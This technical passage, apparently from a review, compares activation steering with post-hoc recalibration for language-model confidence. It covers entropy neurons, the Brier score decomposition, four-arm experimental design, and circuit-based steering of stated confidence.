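Because the term $\alpha Wv$ does not contain $h$, it adds the same number to a given token's logit on every question. The bias terms in vector scaling do this too, but $\alpha Wv$ has only one adjustable parameter. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, write the probability of token $y$ as $\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma_y-A(\lambda))$, where $\lambda$ is the final representation, $\gamma_y$ is the token's row of the matrix and $A$ is the term that makes the probabilities sum to one. $A$ cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so adding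 a fixed vector to $\lambda$ multiplies the odds between any two tokens by a factor that is the same in every context.

If the vector is a difference in means, one can say what the bias consists of. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each context has a freely adjustable final representation, with no normalisation and no further layers, and in which training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. The logits are then the logarithms of those probabilities, up to a constant, and averaging and subtracting gives token $k$ a shift of

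$$m_k=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{positive contexts}}\log p_k-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{negative contexts}}\log p_k$$

Steering multiplies each probability by $e^{\alpha m_k}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the token "90" is typically four times as likely after confident texts as after hesitant ones. Its shift $m_k$ is then $\log 4$, and subtracting the vector at full strength divides its probability by four before rescaling, whatever the question.

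The shift applies to the whole vocabulary, so some of the probability may go to unintended tokens. Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B on a sentence that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", with a vector meant to turn verbs such as "maintain" into "maintains". At intermediate steering strengths, much of the probability went to "to". A confidence score computed only from the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled to sum to one, would not show that probability had moved to other tokens. Park and colleagues propose an alternative, dual steering, that reaches the target with the smallest change to the output distribution.

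*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar rule for concepts, in which each unit of steering strength raises a concept's log-odds by the same amount on every input. The derivation assumes that concepts correspond to nearly perpendicular directions and that the steering direction matches the one a classifier would use. The spread of slopes that Tan and colleagues found shows that the rule can fail badly for individual inputs when the vector is added at a middle layer.

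In a real model, how closely the effect of steering resembles a fixed bias depends on the layer. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained one vector per layer to improve a model's mathematics, using rewards for correct answers instead of difference in means. They then compared the resulting change in the activations at each token with the average change, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the vector was added, fell over the following layers but stayed above 0.3, then rose again towards the output. Steering at an earlier layer therefore produced a change with a common part, which acts like a bias, and a part that depended on the text.

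### Steering as a temperature

The final normalisation makes another effect possible. Suppose one adds a vector $u=\alpha v$ just before it, and suppose that $u$ is perpendicular to $h$ and that the unembedding matrix maps it to zero ($Wu=0$). The vector then has no direct effect on any logit, but it makes the activation longer, and the normalisation divides by that length. In the version without centring (RMSNorm), with its learned multipliers absorbed into $W$ and $d$ coordinates in the activation, the logits before steering are

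$$z=\sqrt d\,\frac{Wh}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Let $r=\lVert u\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ be the added length relative to $h$. By Pythagoras' theorem the new length is $\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so

$$z'=\sqrt d\,\frac{W(h+u)}{\lVert h+u\rVert}=\sqrt d\,\frac{Wh}{\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2}}=\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

This is temperature scaling with $T=\sqrt{1+r^2}$. It keeps the order of the options, and it takes a surprisingly long vector to have much effect:

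| Added length relative to the activation | Temperature | Probability of the top answer (two options, original logit gap of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 94% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 89% |
| 1.73 | 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 3.16 | 72% |

The Jacobian misses this effect altogether. To first order the logits do not change, because the temperature differs from 1 only by about $r^2/2$.

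The derivation ignores the small constant that prevents division by zero. It also ignores that LayerNorm, the version of normalization in older models such as GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and may add a learned bias, which does not shrink when the activation gets longer. It assumes that the vector is perpendicular to the activation, which cannot be true for every activation. If the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $h$ is $c$, the temperature becomes $\sqrt{1+2rc+r^2}$, which is below 1 when adding the vector shortens the activation.

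Even when the vector is perpendicular to every activation, its effect differs from temperature scaling because activations vary in length. Suppose two questions with two options each have activation lengths of 10 and 20, and a vector of length 10 is added to both. This acts as a temperature of 1.41 on the first question and 1.12 on the second. Logit gaps of 2.0 and 1.8 would shrink to 1.41 and 1.61, giving the second question the higher confidence, a reversal that no single output temperature could produce. The steering strength would have to grow in proportion to each activation's length to match a single temperature exactly.

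For a vector that the unembedding matrix does not map to zero, the same algebra gives a combination of bias and temperature:

$$z'=\frac{z+b}{T},\qquad b=\sqrt d\,\frac{Wu}{\lVert h\rVert},\qquad T=\frac{\lVert h+u\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

With two options, this is Platt scaling of the gap between them, with multiplier $1/T$ and an intercept equal to the difference between the two biases, divided by $T$. The multiplier and intercept vary somewhat from question to question, but only with the activation's length and its angle to the vector. Steering this late therefore gains little over output recalibration.

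### Entropy neurons

Language models already contain components that work like the temperature vector. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, a small group of last-layer neurons with large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. (Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens.) In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits, so every direction could affect the logits. But about a dozen directions have almost no effect, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those.

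To test whether these neurons work through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, then repeated the test with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value. Fixing the divisor hardly changed the result for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it could remove most of the effect for six entropy neurons. The entropy neurons changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the most likely token. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families; the largest model was LLaMA2 7B.

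Unlike a fixed steering vector, an entropy neuron's activation varies with the text. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they held one entropy neuron at its average from the first half, the entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. Entropy neurons correspond to the temperature. The same study also describes token frequency neurons, which correspond to the bias. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency.

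Later work supports the mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) switched off the three strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium and again found a much larger effect on entropy than on loss. Removing the normalisation from the network disables the neurons and leaves the model overconfident. But a loss difference of about 2% remained even when the entropies matched, so disabling the neurons cannot be the only cause of that difference. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up the link with repetition and examines whether the neurons help to regulate copying from the prompt.

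Language models can become overconfident after instruction tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, in base and tuned models, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. The comparison covers only the weights, so it leaves open whether tuning changes how strongly the neurons fire, which would alter the temperature without altering the weights.

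### The same two questions under a bias and a temperature

The table gives the probability of A for two questions with options A and B. The logit of A exceeds that of B by 0.4 on the first question and by 3 on the second.

| Correction | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% |
| Steering that shifts the gap by −0.8 | 40% | 90% |
| Temperature of 2 | 55% | 82% |

The shift changes the first answer to B, whereas the temperature changes neither answer. The shift also does not lower the model's confidence on the first question, since the model now gives B a probability of 60%.

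A larger shift would make this worse. Lowering the model's confidence on the second question to 82% would take a shift of −1.5, which would make it give B a probability of 75% on the first question. On a third question where the model preferred B by 3, its confidence would rise from 95% to 99%. A fixed bias between two answers can correct a tendency to choose A too often, but not general overconfidence. Correcting general overconfidence takes a temperature, or steering early enough in the network for the shift to depend on the question.

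Stated confidence is different because its options are numbers that mean the same thing on every question. A bias away from the token "90" and towards "20" pushes stated confidence down on every question, so even steering at the very end of the network can counteract general overconfidence. Temperature scaling alone has no effect if the model always writes its most likely token.

### Choosing the strength

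Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a small amount of steering always increases the cross-entropy of their idealised model, by an amount proportional to $\alpha^2$. On a million tokens of web text, all their test models showed the predicted U-shaped curve with its lowest point near zero, and the authors conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". But the proof assumes that the model's probabilities already match the data. Without that assumption, the expansion has another term:

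$$\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)-\mathrm{CE}(0)\approx\alpha\,\bigl(\mathbb E_{\text{model}}[m]-\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[m]\bigr)+\tfrac12\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{model}}[m]$$

Here $m$ is the shift the vector gives to each token's logit. The first average uses the model's probabilities, and the second uses the actual outcomes. All the terms are also averaged over contexts. Suppose the vector adds 1 to the logit of "yes" and nothing to that of "no". If the model gives "yes" an average probability of 80% and the right answer is yes only 60% of the time, the first term is $0.2\alpha$, and a small negative strength lowers the cross-entropy. The theorem therefore does not rule out gains from steering a miscalibrated model, but it suggests that the same vector will do some harm on text where the model was already well calibrated.

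If the vector is added after the final normalisation, the logits are linear in its strength $\alpha$. The cross-entropy is then convex in $\alpha$, so a simple search finds the best strength, as it does for temperature scaling. Convexity is not guaranteed when the vector is added at earlier layers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that many tokens related to the steered concept gain probability and then lose it as the strength increases. In their idealised model, a token gains probability only while its shift exceeds the average shift of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and this average rises with the strength. The strength at which a token's probability peaks also differs between contexts, which is one argument for choosing the strength separately for each question.

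At very high strengths the question stops mattering. When the added vector dwarfs the original activation, normalisation leaves little except the direction of $v$, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach

$$\mathrm{Norm}(\pm v)\,W^\top$$

for every prompt, where Norm is the final normalisation and the sign is that of $\alpha$. All questions then have the same token probabilities, so AUROC falls to 0.5 even if ECE happens to be low. Choosing the strength by ECE alone can therefore favour a vector that has wiped out the information in the confidence score, and one should check the Brier score or AUROC as well.

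### What only steering can change, and what it lacks

Vector and matrix scaling can change which letter from A to D ranks highest, but no calibrator can change the wording of an answer or the reasoning that leads to it. Steering can change both, because each token the model generates depends on the tokens it has already written.

The vectors of Sinii and colleagues show that a small change can have a large effect. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly made the solution more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised the model's accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the corresponding word was "Step", and adding it worked better than steering when the model always chose its most likely token. This may be because the vector also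 disturbed later tokens, where it was not needed. Changing the first word helped because it led to different solutions, and adjusting the confidence of a finished answer could not have done that.

Those vectors came from training that rewarded right answers. A difference in means only finds the direction that separates two sets of texts, without comparing confidence with accuracy. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) similarly argue that most steering methods optimise stand-ins for correctness, such as truthfulness or expressed confidence. Steering with a difference in means takes accuracy into account only when someone tunes the strength on questions with known answers, the same kind of data that a calibrator needs. This tuning matters a good deal. When Zhao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on PopQA, the ECE of its stated confidence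 fell from 0.492 to 0.111 at a strength of 0.5, but only to 0.170 at 0.8.

Steering can also raise or lower accuracy. In the example with gaps of 0.4 and 3, the shift changes the first answer from A to B, which corrects an error if B is right and introduces one if A is right. Across a whole test, such changes may cancel out, so accuracy can stay the same even when many answers have changed. One way to keep the answers unchanged is to steer only after the model has written them, but this can correct only the model's stated confidence.

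Finally, steering requires access to the activations while the model is running. With open models this takes a few lines of code. Users of a model available only through a company's interface usually cannot steer it, but they can still fit a calibrator to its stated confidence, or to its token probabilities if the company provides them. The exception is steering with a fixed vector added after the final normalisation, which has the same effect as adding a fixed bias to the logits during generation, and some interfaces allow users to add such a bias.

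## When a combination can help: calibration error, discrimination and the order of the two steps

Steering may lower the ECE without doing anything that a calibrator couldn't. To check, one can split the Brier score into the part that recalibration removes and the part that remains.

### The parts of the Brier score

Take all the answers that have the same confidence $c$, and let $a$ be the share of them that are right. Their mean squared error is

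$$a(1-c)^2+(1-a)c^2=(c-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

The first term on the right disappears when confidence equals accuracy, and the second depends only on accuracy. Let $w_g$ be the share of answers at confidence level $g$, and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. Averaging over all levels gives

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(c_g-a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(a_g-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

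because the average of $a_g(1-a_g)$ equals $\bar a(1-\bar a)$ minus the variance of accuracy across levels.

Calibration error resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures discrimination. It is zero when every confidence level has the same accuracy and grows as accuracy differs more between levels. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, and peaks at 0.25 when half of them are. The ten invented answers have a Brier score of 0.292, which is 0.117 (calibration error) − 0.075 (resolution) + 0.25 (uncertainty).

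Some authors call resolution "sharpness", and many combine the last two parts into refinement error, which is uncertainty minus resolution. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) trace the two-part version to Sanders in 1963 and the three-part version to Murphy in 1973. In 2009, Bröcker extended both to all proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score when a forecaster reports the true probabilities. The Brier score and cross-entropy are proper, but ECE is not, because a constant confidence can score as well as the true probabilities.

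### What survives recalibration

The best possible calibrator replaces each confidence level with the accuracy at that level, which removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues prove more generally that, for any proper scoring rule, refinement error is the lowest loss that any function of the model's outputs can reach, and calibration error is how much the best such function lowers the loss. *Calibeating* (2022) points out that refinement could even be defined as the lowest Brier score after relabelling the forecasts.

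Therefore, no calibrator can reduce refinement error, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *CalArena*. A calibrator that maps different confidences to different values leaves refinement error unchanged, and one that maps some of them to the same value can increase it.

Now compare a model without steering (subscript 0) and with steering (subscript 1), each with its own ideal calibrator. The reduction in Brier score due to steering is

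$$\text{gain}=\bigl(\mathrm{Res}_1-\mathrm{Res}_0\bigr)+\bigl[\bar a_0(1-\bar a_0)-\bar a_1(1-\bar a_1)\bigr]$$

Neither calibration error appears in this formula. With a flexible, well-fitted calibrator, steering therefore helps only if it improves discrimination or accuracy. Even fully correcting overconfidence through steering adds nothing, because the calibrator would have corrected it anyway.

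*Safety-Flag* (2026) illustrates the difference with language models that moderate online content. A single fitted temperature cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But if the models' least confident decisions go to a human reviewer, temperature scaling doesn't change which items the reviewer sees, so the error rate on the remaining items stays the same. Reducing that error rate would require a change in how the decisions are ranked by confidence.

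One condition on the criterion is that the calibrator must be flexible enough. In the earlier example, where the model has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 20%, temperature scaling leaves a Brier score of at least 0.25, while a steering vector that lowers every confidence to 0.2 reaches 0.16. The apparent gain of 0.09 comes entirely from the choice of calibrator, since Platt scaling also reaches 0.16 without steering.

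Studies should also always report accuracy next to the Brier score, because the last term of the formula, uncertainty, falls as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction. If steering cuts a model's accuracy from 60% to 20%, uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16, and the recalibrated Brier score improves although the model is much worse. For multiple-choice questions, another approach is to score the probabilities of all the answer options against the correct one. Steering doesn't change which option is correct, so the uncertainty term is the same with and without it.

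### Where better discrimination can come from

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) divides refinement error into irreducible loss, which comes from randomness that no knowledge of the input could remove, and grouping loss, which arises when cases with the same score have different true probabilities. In the paper's example, a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But the rate could be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to generative language models.

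For most factual questions, there is little true randomness in whether a given answer is right, so nearly all of the refinement error is grouping loss, which steering could in principle reduce substantially. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show how to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing the inputs that share a score into regions and measuring how much accuracy varies between them. In the earlier example, where law and arithmetic questions all had a confidence of 0.8 but accuracies of 0.65 and 0.95, the bound is 0.15², or 0.0225. A researcher can calculate this bound before steering. A large value shows that there is room for improvement, but not that a particular vector will achieve it.

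Steering can't supply new information about whether a finished answer is right. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and Tiulpin, 2023) proves a result about refinement which implies that information can be lost but not gained from one layer of a network to the next. Adding the same vector to every activation is reversible, so it doesn't change the information at that layer. Steering improves discrimination only if the later layers then pass on more of that information.

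### Two steering vectors, one criterion

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.30 and its resolution is zero. Its Brier score is 0.33, of which 0.09 is calibration error and 0.24 is uncertainty.

Steering A lowers every confidence to 0.6. Steering B raises confidence to 0.95 for half the answers and lowers it to 0.85 for the other half. The answers at 0.95 are right 80% of the time, and those at 0.85 are right 40% of the time. Neither vector changes any answer. Each confidence level is its own bin in the table.

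| Correction | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.50 |
| Recalibration alone | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Steering A alone | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Steering A, then recalibration | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Steering B alone | 0.30 | 0.3125 | 0.71 |
| Steering B, then temperature scaling | 0.165 | 0.229 | 0.71 |
| Steering B, then Platt scaling | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

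Steering A does only what a calibrator does, so it looks like a complete success on its own, but adding a calibrator to it changes nothing. Steering B leaves the model's average overconfidence unchanged and raises resolution from 0 to 0.04. The raw Brier score barely improves, because calibration error also rises, from 0.09 to 0.1125, so B looks like a failure on its own. Recalibration removes this error and brings the score to 0.20, which the unsteered model can't reach with any calibrator.

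Platt scaling can do this because it has two parameters and there are two confidence levels to correct. The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ have to satisfy

$$a\log\tfrac{0.95}{0.05}+b=\log\tfrac{0.8}{0.2},\qquad a\log\tfrac{0.85}{0.15}+b=\log\tfrac{0.4}{0.6}$$

or $2.944a+b=1.386$ and $1.735a+b=-0.405$. The solution is $a\approx1.48$ and $b\approx-2.97$.

Temperature scaling fails here because it would have to lower 0.85 to 0.40, and it cannot take a value from above 0.5 to below it. The best temperature, about 4, turns the two levels into 0.68 and 0.61, which captures only 0.011 of the 0.04 available from steering B. An ordinary ECE with ten equal bins would hide the problem, because both values would fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where overconfidence and underconfidence nearly cancel, and the ECE would be only 0.04.

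The need for an intercept is general. Berta and colleagues' *Rethinking Early Stopping* analyses a mathematical model in which temperature scaling removes all calibration error if the two classes are equally common, but otherwise needs an intercept to do so. If the classes are "right" and "wrong", they are equally common only when accuracy is 50%, so in this model temperature scaling needs an intercept at any other accuracy.

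### Fitting the calibrator after steering

The calibrator always runs last, so the only choice about order is whether to fit it on the original model's outputs or the steered model's. It should be fitted on the steered model's outputs, because steering changes the relation between confidence and accuracy that the calibrator fits.

Steering A lowers the model's confidence from 0.9 to the correct 0.6, so a calibrator fitted on the unsteered model corrects the same overconfidence a second time. A temperature of 5.4, which correctly maps 0.9 to 0.6 before steering, maps 0.6 to 0.52 afterward, and ECE rises from 0 to 0.08. An old Platt calibrator can do more damage. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.79, it also maps 0.9 to 0.6, but it lowers the steered model's 0.6 to 0.20. The Brier score is then 0.40, worse than the 0.33 of the model with no correction at all. Someone who tested the combination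 this way would conclude that steering and recalibration conflict, although the double correction is the only problem.

Real networks can need very different temperatures after a change that affects confidence. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with and without label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% to discourage overconfidence. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the best temperature was 2.51 after ordinary training and 0.96 with label smoothing. With two options, a temperature of 2.51 would turn a confidence of 0.95 into 0.76, while 0.96 would leave it nearly unchanged. Label smoothing is a training method, but the same reason for refitting the calibrator applies to steering and to every change in its strength, layer or vector.

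### Choosing the strength after recalibration

If steering A and steering B were the same vector at two strengths, a researcher would pick A whether choosing by raw ECE (0 for A, 0.30 for B) or by raw Brier score (0.24 for A, 0.3125 for B). B does better only on the Brier score after recalibration (0.24 for A, 0.20 for B). ECE after recalibration does not distinguish them, since it is zero for both.

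The better procedure fits a calibrator at each candidate strength during the search. For each strength, one runs the steered model on a set of labelled questions, fits a calibrator on some of them and calculates the Brier score on the rest. One then chooses the strength with the lowest score, provided that accuracy hasn't suffered. This follows a rule that DeGroot and Fienberg proposed in 1983, according to *Classifier Calibration*: minimise refinement loss subject to calibration. Kalampalikis and colleagues give a related reason for linking the steps in ordinary training. If one chooses the model first and calibrates it afterwards, calibration has no influence on the choice between equally good models.

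Wang and colleagues set the amount of label smoothing by raw ECE, and their results show the risk of doing so. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced raw ECE from 6.43% to 2.72%, but after temperature scaling ECE was 0.95% with ordinary training and 2.54% with label smoothing. They conclude that methods like label smoothing destroy information about how hard each example is. Their ECE figures alone can't establish this, because ECE doesn't measure refinement. When histogram binning replaced temperature scaling, the figures were closer, at 0.74% and 0.94%, which suggests that much of the difference came from the limits of temperature scaling.

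Experiments that score models by loss give more direct support. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify land use from satellite images. After 50 passes through the training data, one of two learning-rate schedules had the lower loss before temperature scaling, and the other had the lower loss after it. They propose choosing settings by performance after the correction. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues used the same idea to decide when to stop training. Across ten runs of two networks on three image datasets, stopping where the loss after temperature scaling was lowest generally gave a better final model than stopping where the raw loss was lowest and then applying temperature scaling. It also helped on most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but the results on smaller ones were noisy.

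That last result matters for steering, where the labelled set is often small. A flexible calibrator refitted for each of many strengths can overfit, and the search may select a strength that scored well by chance. Platt scaling, which has two parameters, is a reasonable compromise. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues ran roughly 2,000 experiments, and Platt scaling on the logit was among the three best calibrators on average for two-class problems. Binning methods often reduced ECE but did poorly on the Brier score. The experiments did not include language models, so the ranking may not carry over to them.

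### A fair test with four arms

Testing whether the two methods complement each other requires four arms: neither method, recalibration alone, steering alone, and both. The two arms with recalibration each need their own calibrator. Many comparisons omit the combined arm and measure only whether steering or recalibration gives the lower ECE. Such a comparison would rank steering B last, although it is the only method in the example that improves the final result.

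The test also needs four sets of data:

- contrasting texts from which to build the vector
- labelled questions for choosing the layer and strength
- labelled questions for fitting the final calibrator
- labelled questions for the evaluation, which nobody has used for any earlier choice

The last set most needs protecting. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of label smoothing by its ECE on the test data, which makes its raw ECE look better than it would on new images. Using the same data to choose the strength and fit the calibrator is less serious, but the calibrator may then be fitted to unusually favourable outputs. Tuning the strength also uses labelled questions that recalibration alone would not need, so for a fair comparison the recalibration-only arm should get those questions as extra calibration data.

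Nikas and colleagues come close to this design. They built their ambiguity vectors from 907 pairs of sentences and used another 226 to choose the layer. For MMLU, they used the validation questions both to choose the vector and strength and to fit the calibrators, then evaluated on the test questions. They selected the strength by the AUC-EURO of the raw confidence, which improves with calibration as well as discrimination, so the search may have favoured vectors whose benefit a calibrator would duplicate. The gain in AUC-EURO from steering remained after recalibration in only one of their seven models.

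A control with random directions guards against two other explanations. Any long enough vector can act partly as a temperature, whatever its direction. Also, the best of many strengths tried on a limited number of questions will look good partly by chance. The researcher should therefore give the random vectors the same length and position as the real one and tune their strength in the same way. Nikas and colleagues used 20 random directions, and a sentiment vector to test whether any meaningful concept would do. If a vector were no better than a random one, it would beat all 20 about once in 21 attempts.

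All arms are tested on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes much of the noise. In the example, a gain of 0.04 from steering B would be two standard errors from zero with about 80 test questions. A gain of 0.004 would need roughly 950 to reach that level, before allowing for errors in fitting the calibrators.

### Additive, redundant and harmful combinations

Let $B_0$, $B_R$, $B_S$ and $B_{SR}$ be the test Brier scores with neither method, with recalibration alone, with steering alone and with both. If accuracy stays the same, the four scores separate three outcomes:

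| Combination | Brier scores | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $B_{SR}$ is below both $B_R$ and $B_S$ | improves discrimination |
| Redundant | $B_S$ is below $B_0$, but $B_{SR}$ is about equal to $B_R$ | only corrects calibration |
| Harmful | $B_{SR}$ is above $B_R$ | loses discrimination |

"Additive" here means only that both methods together beat either one alone, not that their gains add up exactly. With steering B, recalibration alone lowers the Brier score by 0.09 and steering alone by 0.0175, but together they lower it by 0.13. Whether the methods are additive depends mainly on whether $B_{SR}$ is lower than $B_R$, because a well-fitted calibrator will nearly always improve on a miscalibrated steered model.

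Steering A is redundant, and label smoothing appears to be redundant in the same way. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that label smoothing gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but that it only shifted confidence as a temperature does, without being fitted for that purpose. The paper recommends training without label smoothing and recalibrating afterwards.

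Harmful combinations are easy to miss. Suppose a model starts with the confidences that steering B produced, 0.95 and 0.85, and strong steering then sets them all to 0.6. ECE falls from 0.30 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.3125 to 0.24, so steering has worked by both measures. But a calibrator could have lowered the unsteered model's Brier score to 0.20, and after steering no calibrator can get it below 0.24. Such losses may be common among methods that aim at calibration. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most of the calibration methods they examined were useless or harmful when low confidence was used to detect a network's errors.

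## A direct comparison on stated confidence: editing the overconfidence circuit against four calibrators

Zhao and colleagues ran three of the four arms on stated confidence: no correction, recalibration alone and steering alone. Steering greatly lowered ECE, but Platt scaling lowered it further in every case they compared.

They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta. The questions came from PopQA (14,267 questions), MMLU (14,042) and NQOpen (3,610), which contains factual questions that people typed into Google. They intervened only while the model was rating its finished answer from 0 to 99, so the answers and accuracy stayed the same. Any change in the Brier score therefore comes from the ratings alone.

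### Finding the components that raise confidence

Tracing a rating back through the network requires a measure that changes smoothly, but written ratings move in jumps, such as from 80 to 85. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the logits just before the model writes its rating. Their target-set logit difference (TSLD) compares the logits of six high ratings (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99) with those of six low ones (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30). A higher TSLD means the model more strongly favours a high rating.

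They then took the questions the model had got wrong and replaced its answer in the prompt with the true one, as if the model had given it. In the Feilden example, "politician" would replace "architect". They searched for components using only the questions where this swap lowered the TSLD by more than a set threshold, which meant the model was more confident in its own error than in the truth. They left out the questions where the TSLD rose or changed too little to count.

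The search used a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches a later component. Its score estimates how much of the difference in TSLD between the two prompts passes through it:

$$\phi(e)=\bigl(x_e^{\text{own}}-x_e^{\text{true}}\bigr)\int_0^1\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{TSLD}}{\partial x_e(\gamma)}\,d\gamma$$

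Here $x_e^{\text{own}}$ is the signal on the edge when the prompt contains the model's own answer, and $x_e^{\text{true}}$ is the signal when it contains the true answer. The integral averages the slope of the TSLD along a straight path between these two signals. The slope at a single point can be misleading, because a fully active neuron may have a slope near zero even if switching it off would change the output a lot.

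Zhao and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring components, which they call a Confidence Mover Circuit. The circuit consists of attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), mostly in the middle and late layers. For a given model, it is largely the same across datasets.

The selected components also stayed mostly the same when the procedure varied for Qwen on PopQA. At least nine of the ten remained when the sets of high and low ratings changed. When the request for a rating was reworded, six to eight remained, and the drop in TSLD ranged from 3.35 to 10.63, compared with 7.07 for the original wording. Someone who words the request differently may therefore need to repeat the search.

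### Mean ablation and steering

The researchers tested two ways of changing the ten components, both at the last token before the rating. Let $h$ be a component's output, $\mu_{\text{own}}$ its average over prompts with the model's own wrong answer, and $\mu_{\text{true}}$ its average over the same prompts with the true answer. The two interventions are

$$\text{mean ablation: } h'=\mu_{\text{true}}\qquad\qquad\text{steering: } h'=h-\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{own}}-\mu_{\text{true}})$$

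Mean ablation sets the component's output to $\mu_{\text{true}}$ on every question, which erases whatever the component contributed about the individual question. Steering keeps the differences between questions because it shifts every output by the same amount. For a single component, steering at a strength of 1 would also move the average output on the original prompts to $\mu_{\text{true}}$.

On PopQA, steering at a strength of 0.6 lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020, and mean ablation lowered it to 0.018. The table gives the ECE for the other two datasets and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model on which the researchers repeated the search and the steering.

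| Model and dataset | None | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.295 | 0.201 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.201 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.318 | 0.233 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0.089 | 0.245 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.196 | 0.188 | 0.197 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.112 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.166 |
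| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 0.647 | 0.312 | 0.203 | 0.121 | 0.068 | – | – | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.450 | 0.347 | 0.217 | 0.109 | – | – | 0.615 |

Mean ablation gave inconsistent results. It removed three quarters of the 7B model's ECE on PopQA but almost none on NQOpen, although nine of the ten components were the same on both datasets. Steering worked in every case, and a strength of 0.6 was usually the best or close to it. For the 7B model, ECE was still falling at 0.6, the highest strength in the published results, so its best strength may be higher.

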